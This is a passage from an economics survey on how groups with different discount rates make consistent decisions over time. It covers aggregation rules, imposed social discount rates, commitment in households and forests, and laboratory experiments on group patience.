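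Feng and Ke also suggest treating later generations as later selves of the same people. Constantine and Patience could then use 0.65 for any plan with a final date, and refuse their three-date bargain because tomorrow's selves would object to it. This is less convincing than the case of the selfish generation, because tomorrow's selves are the same people who enjoyed today's gain and object only because that gain is past.

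### Judging a plan by its lowest valuation

Chambers and Echenique (2018), in *On Multiple Discount Rates*, keep ordinary unanimity and weaken stationarity instead. An earlier draft by Chambers and Echenique compares three rules for a planner who faces a set of discount factors:

| Rule | When the planner ranks one stream above another |
|---|---|
| Pareto | Its discounted value is higher at every factor in the set |
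| Utilitarian | Its value is higher when the planner averages the discount functions |
| Maximin | Its lowest normalized value, across all the factors, is higher |

The published version replaces the Pareto rule with a "multi-utilitarian" one, which judges each stream by the worst of several weighted averages.

The Pareto rule is stationary and never overrules a unanimous preference, but it leaves many plans unranked. Constantine and Patience disagree about whether to take 10 today or 15 tomorrow, so the rule does not rank those two options. If they respond by staying with their current plan, either partner can block a change, and the outcome depends heavily on which plan they started with.

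Maximin ranks all plans. It also respects unanimity, because if every member's valuation of a plan rises, the lowest one rises too. But it still led to reversals when the couple used normalized valuations. Pakhnin reports that, according to Chambers and Echenique, a rule is both Paretian and stationary if and only if it is maximin. This seems to contradict Jackson and Yariv's theorem because the two pairs of economists mean different things by stationarity.

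For Jackson and Yariv, putting the same consumption in front of any two streams must leave their ranking unchanged. Chambers and Echenique require this only when one of the streams is constant and the added consumption is at the same constant level. Suppose the status quo provides $\theta$ in every period, and the planner considers switching to a project $x$. For a member with discount factor $\beta$, let $V(x)$ be the project's normalized value, on a scale where the status quo is worth $\theta$. Waiting one period before switching is worth $(1-\beta)\theta + \beta V(x)$, and

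$$(1-\beta)\theta + \beta V(x) \ge \theta \quad \text{exactly when} \quad V(x) \ge \theta.$$

This holds for every member, so it also holds for the lowest valuation. If the couple now gets 6 units a day, a project that provides 5 today and 8 on every later day is worth 6.5 to Constantine and 7.4 to Patience. If the project is postponed by a day, it is worth 6.25 to Constantine and 7.12 to Patience. Maximin ranks the project above the status quo in both cases.

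Under maximin, the planner's choice between two projects can still reverse over time. In an example that Chambers and Echenique use for a different purpose, the discount factors are 0.2 and 0.8, and the options are 1 unit after one period or 2 units after two. The lowest valuations are 0.16 for the first option and 0.064 for the second, so the planner chooses the 1 unit. A period later they are 0.2 and 0.32, and the planner prefers the 2 units. A government could therefore rely on maximin to decide whether to build a railway, but not to decide which of two railways to build.

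Chambers and Echenique defend the weaker axiom because a planner may value smoothness. A common first period can change the ranking of two streams for a good reason, by making one of them smoother. Mapping Ignorance's *How to choose a discount rate for long term public policies* describes the choice between the utilitarian and maximin rules as one between degrees of fairness, because the utilitarian rule excludes some comparisons between generations that fairness requires.

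Under maximin, even an eccentric discount factor counts as much as the others. In *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024) let the planner add a penalty to the valuation at each factor before taking the lowest. A factor with no penalty has the planner's full confidence, and one with an infinite penalty drops out. Suppose the couple adds 0.5 to Constantine's normalized valuations. They still prefer 15 tomorrow to 10 today, but they now switch to the 10 when both offers are delayed by three days rather than two. Dong-Xuan and Bich acknowledge that such a planner is time inconsistent. If the planner also respects unanimity among a panel of experts, only the rates that the experts recommend can count.

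Some groups might accept small reversals. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) considers preferences over single dated rewards and links the size of a stationarity violation to whether an exponential discount function exists close to the actual one. It measures closeness by the logarithm of the ratio between the two functions. By this measure, the couple's equal-weight sum stays fairly close to Patience's discounting, because it always gives a delayed benefit between half and all of the value Patience gives it.

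### Separating tastes from patience

Hayashi and Lombardi keep full stationarity and weaken unanimity differently from Feng and Ke. Their condition, consensus Pareto, requires the planner to follow a unanimous preference only if every member would still have it when using any other member's discount factor. For the condition to apply to a plan, Constantine and Patience must each prefer it at both his discount factor of 0.5 and hers of 0.8.

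The five-day change fails this test. Both partners wanted it, but the couple rejected it when they used Patience's discount factor and averaged their felicities. At Patience's factor, the change would be worth −0.031 under Constantine's tastes. The partners agree on it only because they discount differently, so a planner can reject it without violating consensus Pareto.

Hayashi and Lombardi prove that when members have different discount factors and independent tastes, a planner meets the condition only by using a weighted average of their felicities and one member's discount factor. Constantine's tastes can therefore count even if the couple uses Patience's discount factor, but the couple still cannot use a compromise factor such as 0.65. If the partners have the same felicity, consensus Pareto is no weaker than ordinary unanimity, and the original three-date bargain still rules out any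 compromise.

They then require that the planner treat members alike and that a small change in members' preferences not cause a jump in the planner's. The felicities must then have equal weight, and the discount factor must always come from the same rank in the group, such as the lowest, the median or the highest. A village that sometimes used its third-ranked factor and sometimes its fourth would have to jump from one to the other at some point.

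Pakhnin notes that the median person is typically much less patient than the most patient one, whose discount rate determines the long-run interest rate in Ramsey's model. A planner who uses the median rate therefore gives future generations less weight than the market interest rate implies. Another advantage of the highest discount factor is that a planner who uses it and averages everyone's felicities satisfies intergenerational Pareto, although later generations of the most patient line get no separate weight.

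Hayashi and Lombardi defend consensus Pareto by arguing that people are not fully responsible for their patience. They cite Gary Becker and Casey Mulligan's view that parents' choices shape it, but admit the precise causes are unclear. They also acknowledge a technical drawback in that the condition treats a person's felicity and discount factor as separate facts, although both are parts of a single set of preferences. They suggest that one could restate the condition without this separation using a technique by Antoine Billot and Xiangyu Qu.

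### Imposing one rate on everybody

A planner could also ignore how patient people are, keep their felicities and discount everything at one chosen rate. The rate determines which unanimous preferences the planner overrides. If the planner uses one member's discount factor, it refuses only unanimously preferred changes like the five-day one, and refuses none if everyone has the same felicities. A factor between the members' factors also rules out some three-date bargains, and one outside their range overrides even some unanimous choices between two dated benefits. For example, Constantine and Patience would both rather have 10 today than 90 in ten days, but a planner who does not discount at all would make them wait ten days for 11.

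The usual argument for a very low rate is that welfare should count equally whenever it occurs. Pakhnin recounts that Ramsey called discounting later generations "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) points out that discounting also creates inequality among people alive at the same time. At a rate of 3%, with 25 years between generations, the lifetime welfare of people over 50 counts for twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's.

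Stern's rate of 0.1% follows from this principle. He discounts only because future generations might not exist, a risk that does not depend on anyone's impatience. At his rate, someone living a century from now counts for 90% as much as someone alive today. Nordhaus derived his rate of 1.5% from market interest rates because he thought the rate should reflect people's actual decisions. At that rate, the same future person counts for 23%. Pakhnin reports that the estimated social cost of carbon emissions in 2020 was about $300 a tonne under Stern's discounting and $35 under Nordhaus's.

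Treating all dates equally also causes problems. Koopmans warned of an "indefinitely postponed splurge", in which each generation consumes nothing because reinvesting would always do more good later. Mogensen argues in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that a generation may legitimately be partial to people who are nearer to it in time. This would justify a positive discount rate, but not necessarily a constant one, because a parent may care much more about a child than a grandchild but equally about people born 500 and 525 years from now.

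Andrew Caplin and John Leahy argued in 2004 that a planner should be more patient than individuals are. People's choices today reflect how they value the future now, but not how they will value it when it arrives. Suppose someone has a daily discount factor of 0.8 and will tomorrow value today's enjoyment, by then a memory, at half its original worth. If the planner gives tomorrow's self a fifth of the weight of today's self, today's enjoyment counts for $1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 1.1$ and tomorrow's for $0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0$. The planner's discount factor is then about 0.91, and it would be above 0.8 even if the memory kept its full value. Under this argument, the planner may overrule what everyone wants today on behalf of what they will want later, but the planner's discount factor depends on how much weight later selves get.

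Farhi and Werning's *Inequality and Social Discounting* (2007) gives another reason to count later generations' welfare directly. It models altruistic families whose tastes change in ways that nobody else can observe. In this model, a planner who considers only the first generation's welfare must let inequality grow without limit while everyone's consumption approaches zero. Feng and Ke observe that this work and Caplin and Leahy's usually assume one representative person per generation, which leaves open which people the planner should be more patient than.

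A common rate for the distant future might also emerge without anyone imposing it. In *Nondogmatic Social Discounting* (2020), Antony Millner considers planners who have different ethical views but admit they might change their minds. According to Dong-Xuan and Bich, such planners can disagree on all the ethical questions that usually divide people on discounting and still agree on the long-run rate.

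A simplified version with Constantine and Patience shows why. Suppose each values the prospects from tomorrow onwards by giving 90% weight to their own view and 10% to the other's, and then applies their own discount factor. For the first day of delay, their factors are still 0.5 and 0.8. For the second, they are 0.53 and 0.77, because each factor now partly reflects how the other person would discount that day. By the tenth, they are 0.72 and 0.73, and both approach 0.734 as the delay grows.

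This agreement overrides neither partner, but it does not make the couple consistent. Neither partner now has a constant factor, and they still disagree about the near future. If a planner used 0.734 for every delay, it would refuse some three-date bargains that both partners want. Millner's argument also applies better to ethical opinions than to tastes. An economist may well think a colleague could be right about future generations, but Constantine can know that Patience is more patient without wondering whether his own impatience is a mistake.

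Critics of an imposed rate object that public decisions should reflect only the preferences of people now alive. Feng and Ke name Otto Eckstein, Joe Bain and Stephen Marglin among the economists who held this view. The objection is strong for a household, where the people who want a change will bear all its consequences. It is weaker for climate policy, because the people whose wishes the planner overrides are only some of those affected.

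If a government does fix a rate, the officials who apply it will change, and so will their views about what is good. Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, asks what could then justify a fixed schedule of discount rates. In Webb's model, the decision maker evaluates future outcomes by current utility, and discounting is kept separate from changes in that utility. The main condition is that trade-offs between times stay the same when tastes change. An institution that accepts this condition can revise its view of how much parks matter compared with roads without revising how much next year matters compared with this one.

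Some economists propose discounting private consumption at one rate and environmental quality at a lower one. This treats all people alike, but Pakhnin points out that the sum of the two discounted streams is no longer stationary and that environmental quality eventually determines every decision. Two goods with different discount rates cause the same problem as two people with different rates, so a planner who wants consistency needs one rate for all goods and all people.

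## How inconsistent planners behave with and without commitment

A planner who keeps equal weights on Constantine and Patience, and judges every date in the same way, will repeatedly make plans and then abandon them. The result depends on whether the planner foresees these reversals and can prevent them. A naive planner wrongly expects to follow the plan. A sophisticated planner correctly predicts all later choices and makes the best decision today given them. A committed planner can bind later decisions to the plan that looks best now.

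Suppose the couple owns a forest, and their discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 now apply to years. If each partner's valuation counts for half, the options are:

| When they fell the trees | Timber | Worth now to Constantine | Worth now to Patience | Joint value now | Joint value a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 | |
| After one year | 100 | 50 | 80 | 65 | 100 |
| After two years | 150 | 37.5 | 96 | 66.75 | 97.5 |

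A committed couple waits two years. A naive couple plans to do the same, but after one year, felling the trees at once is worth 100 to them and waiting another year is worth only 97.5, so they fell the trees. Judged from the start, this is the worst of the three outcomes. A sophisticated couple knows they would not wait for the second year, so they compare felling now, worth 66, with felling after one year, worth 65, and fell the trees now.

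Foresight can leave a couple worse off. Suppose the trees could also stand for a third year and then yield 228. The naive couple plans to wait three years. After one year they still prefer to wait, which they value at 101.5, over cutting for 100. After two years they cut for 150, because they value waiting at only 148.2. Valued from the start, that outcome is worth 66.75. The sophisticated couple predicts that they would cut after two years, and that this would lead them to cut after one, so they again cut now for 66.

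In the original example, the sophisticated couple would sacrifice up to 0.75 units today for a way to commit. The naive couple would sacrifice nothing, because they expect to follow their plan anyway. But compared with felling now, waiting two years would leave Patience 30 units better off and Constantine 28.5 units worse off, so Constantine has good reason to refuse to commit.

### A game between the planner's successive selves

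Economists model sophisticated choice as a game in which the planner at each date is a separate player who controls only that date's decision. If there is a last date, the players can usually solve the game by working backwards, as the couple did with the forest. Without a last date, the game may have no simple solution, or it may have several.

Suppose the couple's roof leaks, and they again discount by the day. A repair lowers their felicity by 100 units on the day they do it and raises it by 52 every day after that. Their joint value is 30 if they repair the roof today, 31.2 if they do it tomorrow and 28.6 if they do it the day after. A naive couple puts the repair off every day and never does it.

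A sophisticated couple who expect to repair the roof tomorrow will wait. But they will face the same choice tomorrow, so they should expect to wait again. If they expect never to repair it, they will repair it today, because 30 is better than nothing. So they cannot correctly predict that they will always repair a leaking roof, or that they will always leave it, and then follow that rule. Repairing it only on odd-numbered days is an equilibrium, and so is repairing it only on even-numbered days. They could also repair it with a probability of 5/7 each day, which makes them indifferent between acting and waiting.

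Threats can create further equilibria. In Pitis's example of work and play, an agent whose later choices depend only on the current state always plays, for a total of 1.00. Suppose instead that the agent plans to play once and then work, and expects any further day of play to lead to playing forever. From the second day, working is worth 3.00 and playing again is worth 1.00, so the agent works. The best plan is then an equilibrium without outside commitment.

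This solution is fragile because, after a lapse, the agent would do better to forgive it and go back to work, and an agent that expects forgiveness has no reason to resist playing again. The threat also fails if there is a known last day. The agent will play on that day whatever has happened before, so it has no reason to resist playing the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day.

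### Sharing a stock without commitment

In *On Time-Consistent Policy Rules for Heterogeneous Discounting Programs*, Drugeon and Wigniolle (2015) narrow the possibilities by considering only smooth rules that depend on the current capital stock. They assume that a well-behaved equilibrium of this kind exists without proving it in general, but they solve several examples explicitly.

One of their examples, with logarithmic felicity, also fits a stock of heating oil. Suppose Constantine and Patience have separate heaters and a shared supply of 100 litres that must last indefinitely. A planner who gives them equal weight would allocate the oil as follows:

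| Day | Constantine, with commitment | Patience, with commitment | Each partner, without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 11.4 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 1.9 | 0.7 |

The last column describes both a naive and a sophisticated planner. To see why they act alike, suppose the planner leaves $K$ litres for tomorrow. If later planners always use fixed proportions of the stock, 1% more oil tomorrow means 1% more for each partner on every later day. With logarithmic felicity, this adds the same amount to each day's felicity whatever the proportions are. Today's planner therefore maximizes

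$$\tfrac12 \ln c_C + \tfrac12 \ln c_P + \left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{0.5}{1-0.5} + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{0.8}{1-0.8}\right)\ln K + \text{constant},$$

where $c_C$ and $c_P$ are today's amounts for Constantine and Patience. The number in brackets is 2.5. What the planner expects of later planners affects only the constant, so it cannot change today's decision. Both kinds of planner use $1/(1+2.5)$, or 28.6%, of the remaining oil every day. The naive planner intends to follow the committed plan from tomorrow but never does.

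With other felicity functions, expectations matter. A planner who foresees that later planners will waste some of the oil has a reason to leave them less. But the planner also has a reason to leave them more, because the waste will make oil scarcer later. These two reasons cancel out exactly when felicity is logarithmic. If both partners instead have power felicity with a $\gamma$ of 2, so that they dislike uneven consumption more, a naive planner uses 15.5% of the oil on the first day and a sophisticated one uses 13.2%.

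Drugeon and Wigniolle also compare the members' welfare, assuming logarithmic felicity and a resource that grows at a constant rate. Without commitment, the impatient member does better than under the committed plan, the patient member does worse, and the weighted total of their welfare is lower. In the example of the couple's oil, a committed planner could achieve the same total as a sophisticated one with about a fifth less oil.

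Both partners would also be better off if Patience lent Constantine a litre on the first day and got it back on the second. But a planner who divides the remaining oil equally every day ignores such debts, so Patience would never get the litre back. Heal and Millner object to sophisticated planning partly because it leaves gains like this unused. They ask what reason a planner who gives up efficiency still has to maximize a weighted sum of utilities.

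In Drugeon and Wigniolle's solution, everyone keeps consuming a positive amount in the long run, including the impatient people whose consumption falls towards zero under efficient plans. The interest rate settles between the members' discount rates. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, equal weights and logarithmic felicity, it settles at about 1.5% per period, compared with 1.01% when the most patient people determine it.

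Private markets would not produce this outcome on their own, but Drugeon and Wigniolle show that a government could, using taxes, public debt and initial transfers. In the example, the government would take about 0.5% of the patient person's capital and interest each period, and add about 0.5% to the impatient person's.

Their later paper, *On Time-Consistent Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2017), extends the analysis to members who are themselves present-biased. It compares this game with another solution, in which the planner also gives weight to people's later selves and applies a single discount factor higher than any member's. This planner is therefore consistent but more patient than every member, as in Feng and Ke's model.

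### Commitment between spouses

Households can be inconsistent even if their members are equally patient. *Time-Consistent Individuals, Time-Inconsistent Households* (Hertzberg 2026) models two spouses who have the same discount factor and share their wealth, but care more about their own consumption than about each other's. Each decides separately how much to spend. Both overspend because each knows that the other will use part of any savings.

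Suppose two spouses have £100,000 to spend over two years, earn no interest and do not discount. Both get logarithmic utility from each year's spending, and they split whatever is left equally in the second year. They agree that the best plan gives each of them £25,000 a year. Without commitment, if each cares only about their own spending, they each spend £33,333 in the first year and £16,667 in the second. They would give up 5.7% of their wealth to commit to the agreed plan. If each cares about their own spending three times as much as about the other's, they each spend £30,000 in the first year, and commitment is worth 2% of their wealth. Hertzberg proves that the value of commitment rises with self-interest, as it does in this example.

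These spouses would both vote for commitment because it holds them to a plan they agree on. Constantine and Patience disagree, and a commitment to wait for the timber would settle their disagreement in Patience's favour. An economist who knew only that a household kept breaking its plans could not tell whether commitment would help everyone in it.

Separate accounts do not fully prevent overspending in Hertzberg's model. If one spouse is much richer, the poorer one can spend freely and expect help later. If they are about equally rich, each can save less and rely on the other to pay for shared goods such as housing. Spouses may still prefer a joint account if its protection against uneven luck outweighs the harm from overspending. Hertzberg suggests that rules requiring both spouses to approve pension withdrawals can act as a commitment device.

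Real couples can usually commit to some extent. *Household Intertemporal Behaviour* (Mazzocco, 2007) compares households that can commit to an efficient plan with households that cannot. *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply* (Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues, 2023) adds a middle case, limited commitment, and finds that it fits American couples best overall.

Suppose two spouses share 100 units a year equally. One of them then gets a job offer that would make living alone as good as receiving 60 units a year in the marriage. Under full commitment, this spouse still gets 50. Under limited commitment, the couple raises this spouse's share to 60, just enough to prevent a separation, and keeps it there even if the offer later lapses. Without commitment, they bargain again every year, so this spouse's share rises while the offer lasts and falls afterwards.

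People may also want to leave an agreement for reasons other than job offers. Suppose each of the two families sharing the orchard owns half of it and could leave with that half at any time. Under the efficient plan, the impatient family borrows first and repays later, but it would want to leave long before repayment starts.

 

With logarithmic felicity and a discount rate of 5%, the impatient family would want to leave after about 17 years. It would still be eating 144 crates a year, compared with the 100 it would get from its own half, but the later years below 100 would outweigh the remaining years above it. If the impatient family could leave without penalty, the patient family would have no reason to lend to it.

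### Voting over commitment

Larger groups may have to vote on whether to commit. *Collective Self-Control* (Lizzeri and Yariv, 2017) studies voters who are each time inconsistent and can pay for commitment before deciding when to consume. Society can make each of these decisions collectively or leave it to individuals.

*Collective Self Control*, a 2015 working paper, finds that welfare is highest when society either makes both commitment and consumption decisions collectively or leaves both to individuals. Which of the two is better depends on how time inconsistency varies across the population. If only consumption is collective, nobody buys commitment, probably because one voter's private commitment cannot change what the majority later chooses. The voters who most want commitment when consumption is private may also want it least when consumption is collective.

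Governments can undo the commitments people make for themselves. In *Government policy with time inconsistent voters*, Bisin, Lizzeri and Yariv consider people who lock their savings away in assets they cannot easily sell. When these people later want to spend more, they support a government that borrows on their behalf. Expecting this, they rearrange their savings, which leads to still more public debt. Banning such assets, or requiring a balanced budget in the constitution, could therefore make people better off.

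### What commitment costs in flexibility

A binding plan also prevents changes that the planner would have wanted. Suppose a disease might appear in the couple's forest after one year and make the timber worthless by the second year. If this happens after the couple has irrevocably committed to wait, they lose the timber's entire value. A chance of disease above 1.1% makes felling now the better choice.

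The couple could instead require both partners' consent to any change of plan. Heal and Millner favour this kind of stability for public decisions. If the trees are healthy after one year, Constantine wants to fell them, but Patience refuses because waiting is worth 120 to her and felling only 100. If the trees are diseased, they agree to fell them.

But a veto can also block a good change. Suppose the trees are healthy and a buyer offers 110 after one year. Judged from the start, selling is worth 71.5 and waiting is worth only 66.75, yet Patience would still refuse to sell.

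A fine for felling early avoids this problem. Without one, the couple would accept anything above 97.5 after one year, although at the start they want to accept only offers above 102.7. A fine of 5 units roughly closes this gap:

| Rule | Healthy trees, offer of 100 | Diseased trees | Healthy trees, offer of 110 | Chance of disease above which felling now is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | Wait | Lose the timber | Wait | 1.1% |
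| Both must consent | Wait | Fell | Wait | 43% |
| Fine of 5 | Wait | Fell and pay | Fell and pay | 15% |

The last column leaves out the possibility of a better offer. The fine is more flexible than the veto, but the couple has to pay it even when felling early is plainly right. They could waive it for diseased trees, but after one year they would be tempted to classify healthy trees as diseased.

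A shorter commitment would not help here. If the couple bound themselves for only one year, much as an artificial agent does under N-step commitment, they would fell the trees as soon as the year ended. They would get the outcome worth 65, less than if they had felled the trees at the start.

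## What experiments show about groups deciding over time

How often collective inconsistency matters depends partly on how much people differ in patience. The broadest evidence comes from the 2012 Global Preference Survey of 76 countries, described in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018). Respondents, a nationally representative sample in each country, chose five times between a payment today and a larger one in 12 months. The later payment went up or down after each answer, so the five answers placed each person at one of 32 levels of patience. The payments were hypothetical, but Falk and colleagues had picked the questions that best predicted choices about real money in an earlier trial. Respondents also rated their own willingness to wait, and this rating makes up 29% of the final patience score.

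Some of the large variation within countries comes from careless answers, so it probably overstates how much people in the same country disagree. But the scores are not just noise, since people with higher scores are more likely to save and tend to have more education. In *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences*, Becker, Borner and colleagues (2026) compare several international data sets and find broadly similar patterns, with some systematic differences between methods of measurement. The 2012 survey asked about only one delay, so its answers can be used to rank people by patience but not to test whether any of them discount exponentially.

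### Choosing for other people

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) asked whether people choosing for a group whose members discount at different rates show the present bias that a weighted sum of the members' utilities would produce. Sixty participants at the University of California, Los Angeles, each made 38 choices between two plans for a group of three. After every choice, a computer paired the participants at random and gave each a place in a group. It then paid them whatever their partner had chosen for that place, so nobody's choice affected their own pay. Participants earned $39 on average, plus $5 for turning up.

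The experimenters assigned each group member a discount factor. Blue, red and grey tokens stood for consumption in three successive periods, and a member's discount factor determined how many cents each token was worth. A member with a factor of 0.9 got 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one. In the main sessions, participants saw only the resulting amounts in cents. Participants in control sessions saw the tokens and discount factors instead, and made much the same choices.

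In one pair of choices, the first two members had factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third got 80 cents whatever happened:

| Plan | Member 1 (0.2) | Member 2 (0.9) | Member 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 tokens in period 1 | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 tokens in period 2 | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 tokens in period 2 | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 tokens in period 3 | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

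A planner who adds up the payoffs takes the 105 in the first choice and the 160 in the second, as more than a third of the participants did. Over several such pairs of choices, 75% of the participants were present-biased and only one never reversed. The others were either biased toward the future or reversed in both directions.

One careless answer was enough to class a participant as inconsistent, so consistent planners are more common than the figure of one in sixty suggests. Carelessness does not explain the present bias, though, because it would cause reversals in both directions. Jackson and Yariv calculate that random choices would almost never have produced so many present-biased participants.

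Most participants also cared about equality. Jackson and Yariv modelled this by scoring each plan as

$$a \times \text{total payoff} - (1-a) \times \text{standard deviation of payoffs},$$

where the standard deviation measures how unequal the three payoffs are. If everyone has the same $a$, the best fit is 0.75. Such a planner will give up a cent of the total only if this lowers the standard deviation by more than 3 cents. This model predicts about 72% of the choices, and giving each participant their own $a$ raises that to 82%. Just under a third of participants acted as if only the total mattered, while between 15% and 25% cared mostly about equality.

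A mild concern for equality does not remove the reversal. In the second choice above, taking the 160 raises the total by 20 cents and the standard deviation by about 19. A planner with $a = 0.75$ still takes it, but one with $a = 0.4$ takes the 105 both times. However, the participants most concerned about equality were not consistent overall and tended to reverse in both directions. The lowest payoff in the group had little separate influence. In two choices where one plan had both the higher total and the more equal payoffs, participants' choice of that plan differed by only 4 percentage points depending on whether it also had the better lowest payoff.

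Participants judged near and distant offers in one sitting and received all their pay at the session, so the design tests stationarity but can't show whether anyone would later abandon a plan. Jackson and Yariv had several reasons for avoiding real delays. A late payment changes when people get cash but not necessarily when they consume, because they can borrow or draw on savings. Students often don't know how much money they will need in a few weeks. Some participants might also have been inconsistent on their own, which would have made it hard to isolate the effect of combining their preferences. Finally, the participants' own discount factors might have been too similar over any delay practical in a laboratory.

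These are good reasons for the design, but it meant that participants in the main sessions were dividing cents among strangers and need not have thought about time at all. The first member's 160 tokens in period 3, for example, appeared simply as 6 cents. Someone choosing for a real impatient person might well think that such a figure understates how much the person will enjoy a later benefit, and so discount it less steeply.

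In additional sessions, participants voted on the plans. Jackson and Yariv report that cycles were common and almost exactly as the theory of voting predicted, although they leave out the detailed results.

### Groups that kept to their answers

Experimenters have to bring groups back later to find out whether they change their minds. *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions* (Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon, 2013) reports an experiment in which 60 students at the University of Rennes attended three sessions four weeks apart. Each student made a series of choices that showed what earlier payment they considered as good as €100 four or eight weeks later. The students also made such choices in groups of five, for €500 that they would share equally. As in Halevy's experiment, comparing answers within and between sessions tests for stationarity, time invariance and time consistency.

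Without negotiating, group members stated their preferred figures anonymously in four straw polls, saw everyone's figures each time, and then voted. The median vote became the group's answer.

Denant-Boemont and colleagues counted an answer as patient if it showed no discounting of the later payment. Of the individual answers, 42.3% were patient, compared with 80.6% of the group answers. Ten of the 12 groups gave at least four patient answers out of six, compared with 30% of individuals. Impatience declined with delay for 58% of individuals but for none of the groups.

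The groups were also more consistent. Ahead of the last session, individuals gave figures that were on average about 3% lower than those they gave on the day, so they were more patient than they had planned, the opposite of present bias. For groups, the gap was about 1% and not statistically significant. With only 12 groups, the experiment could easily have missed a small inconsistency.

Denant-Boemont and colleagues then simulated a planner who combined the members' individual answers. This planner was inconsistent by about 4% in the last session, so real groups did better than averaging would have. But Jackson and Yariv's theorem assumes consistent members, and these members were already inconsistent, with errors that closely resemble the planner's, so the simulation is not a clean test of the theorem.

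The groups' consistency may also result largely from their patience. A group that never discounts gives the same answer, €500, to every question in every session, so it automatically passes all three tests. This is compatible with the theorem, under which a group can be consistent if it adopts the discount factor of one of its members. If 30% of students are patient, about 84% of randomly chosen groups of five will include at least one patient student. That is close to the share of groups that were patient, although with so few groups the match could be a coincidence.

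### The influence of the member who gains most from waiting

A larger experiment gives more direct evidence that the member keenest to wait leads the group. In *Collective Intertemporal Decisions and Heterogeneity in Groups*, Glätzle-Rützler, Lergetporer and Sutter (2021) studied 753 people, who made 20 choices between €10.10 at once and a larger sum in four weeks. The later sum rose from each choice to the next by 30 cents for participants with the standard list, 50 cents for those with a "high" list and 10 cents for those with a "low" list.

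Everyone first chose alone. Groups then had to agree on when to wait, although each member's pay still came from their own list. Members submitted proposals, chatted for a minute if these did not match, and tried again until they did. The table shows the average number of times, out of 20, that participants chose to wait:

| Participants | First answers, alone | Second answers |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals who answered alone twice | 15.30 | 15.35 |
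| Three people with standard lists | 15.72 | 16.76 |
| Two high lists, one low | 14.59 | 16.54 |
| One high list, two low | 13.33 | 16.54 |
| Pairs who chatted but did not have to agree | 14.73 | 15.23 |

When all members had the standard list, the effect was modest and only marginally significant. Each additional decision to wait means accepting about 30 cents less for a four-week delay. The increase in patience came entirely from groups with at least one very patient member, where the average number of decisions to wait rose from 16.69 to 18.5. Groups without such a member did not become significantly more patient.

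The mixed groups changed more. When two members had high lists, the member with the low list chose to wait 6.41 more times than when alone, while the other two hardly changed. Majority influence doesn't seem to explain this, because when only one member had a high list, the two with low lists chose to wait more often, and the group ended up as patient as the groups with two high lists.

A planner who added up the payoffs would have groups with two high lists wait more often than groups with one, because the total reward for waiting rises by €1.10 from one choice to the next in the first case and by only 70 cents in the second. But both groups averaged 16.54. Still, the people who gave way may have done others a favour without sacrificing much. In the fifth choice, waiting earned someone with a low list an extra 50 cents and someone with a high list an extra €2.50. Consistent with this, people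 with low lists who described themselves as more altruistic tended to give way more, though the evidence is weak.

The experiment varied how much people gained from waiting, not how heavily they discounted the future. But random assignment rules out the possibility that patient people get their way only because they are cleverer or better negotiators. Since the earlier payment was always immediate, the results do not show whether the groups were present-biased.

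### Discussion, voting rules and selection

The need to reach a common answer seems to do more to make people patient than any arguments they make. The pairs in the last row of the table chatted for three minutes and then decided separately, and they changed their choices very little. When pairs with the same mixture of lists had to agree, the person with the low list moved to the other's position. At Rennes, members exchanged only numbers, and their groups still became much more patient.

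The chats give some idea of how groups reached agreement. Two research assistants, who did not know which lists the members had, classified the messages. In 43% of groups, two members already agreed and the third adapted, while 22% of groups compromised. Only 8% gave in to a single member who refused to move. About half of all participants said they were willing to adapt. Members fairly often asked for more patience, and those with high lists were more likely than those with low lists to ask others to change.

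The voting rule alone cannot explain why groups at Rennes were more patient than their members. Under a median vote, a five-member group gives a patient answer only if at least three members vote for one. If each member had voted as they answered alone, with a 42% chance of being patient, only about 36% of group answers would have been patient. In fact, 81% were, so many people must have voted for more patience than they had shown on their own. The group's answer was more patient than a member's own in 54% of cases and less patient in 8%.

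Denant-Boemont and colleagues suspect a bandwagon effect, in which people move toward the option they expect to win. Their design may have encouraged this, because €500 is an obvious choice for members who want to agree on a figure, while impatient members have no equally obvious figure to settle on. Groups may therefore appear patient because €500 is the easiest figure to agree on.

Requiring unanimity gives both patient and impatient members a veto, so it need not favour patience. Still, Denant-Boemont and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which it produced more patient choices than majority voting. In Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues' experiment, few members held out for immediate payment, although any of them could have.

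Students who sign up for three sessions over eight weeks, with a €20 attendance fee paid only at the end, are probably better than most at planning. This selection is a more serious concern for measuring the overall level of patience than for comparing groups with individuals, because the same students answered both ways. It could still affect the comparison indirectly if, as a result, nearly every group has a patient member who leads the others. Groups of people less used to planning might have no such member to follow.

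### Couples and their spending

Couples sometimes compromise instead of following the more patient partner. Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues describe an experiment by Carlsson and others with spouses in rural China, whose joint decisions fell between the wife's and the husband's preferences. They also cite Shapiro's finding that groups of four were more patient than individuals but pairs were not. Denant-Boemont and colleagues report two experiments in which couples' joint choices were not stationary. These findings are closer to what a weighted sum predicts. Spouses live with each other's choices for years, so an impatient spouse has less reason to concede to reach a quick agreement.

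According to Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues, Schaner found that couples whose discount factors were further apart made more inefficient decisions about saving.

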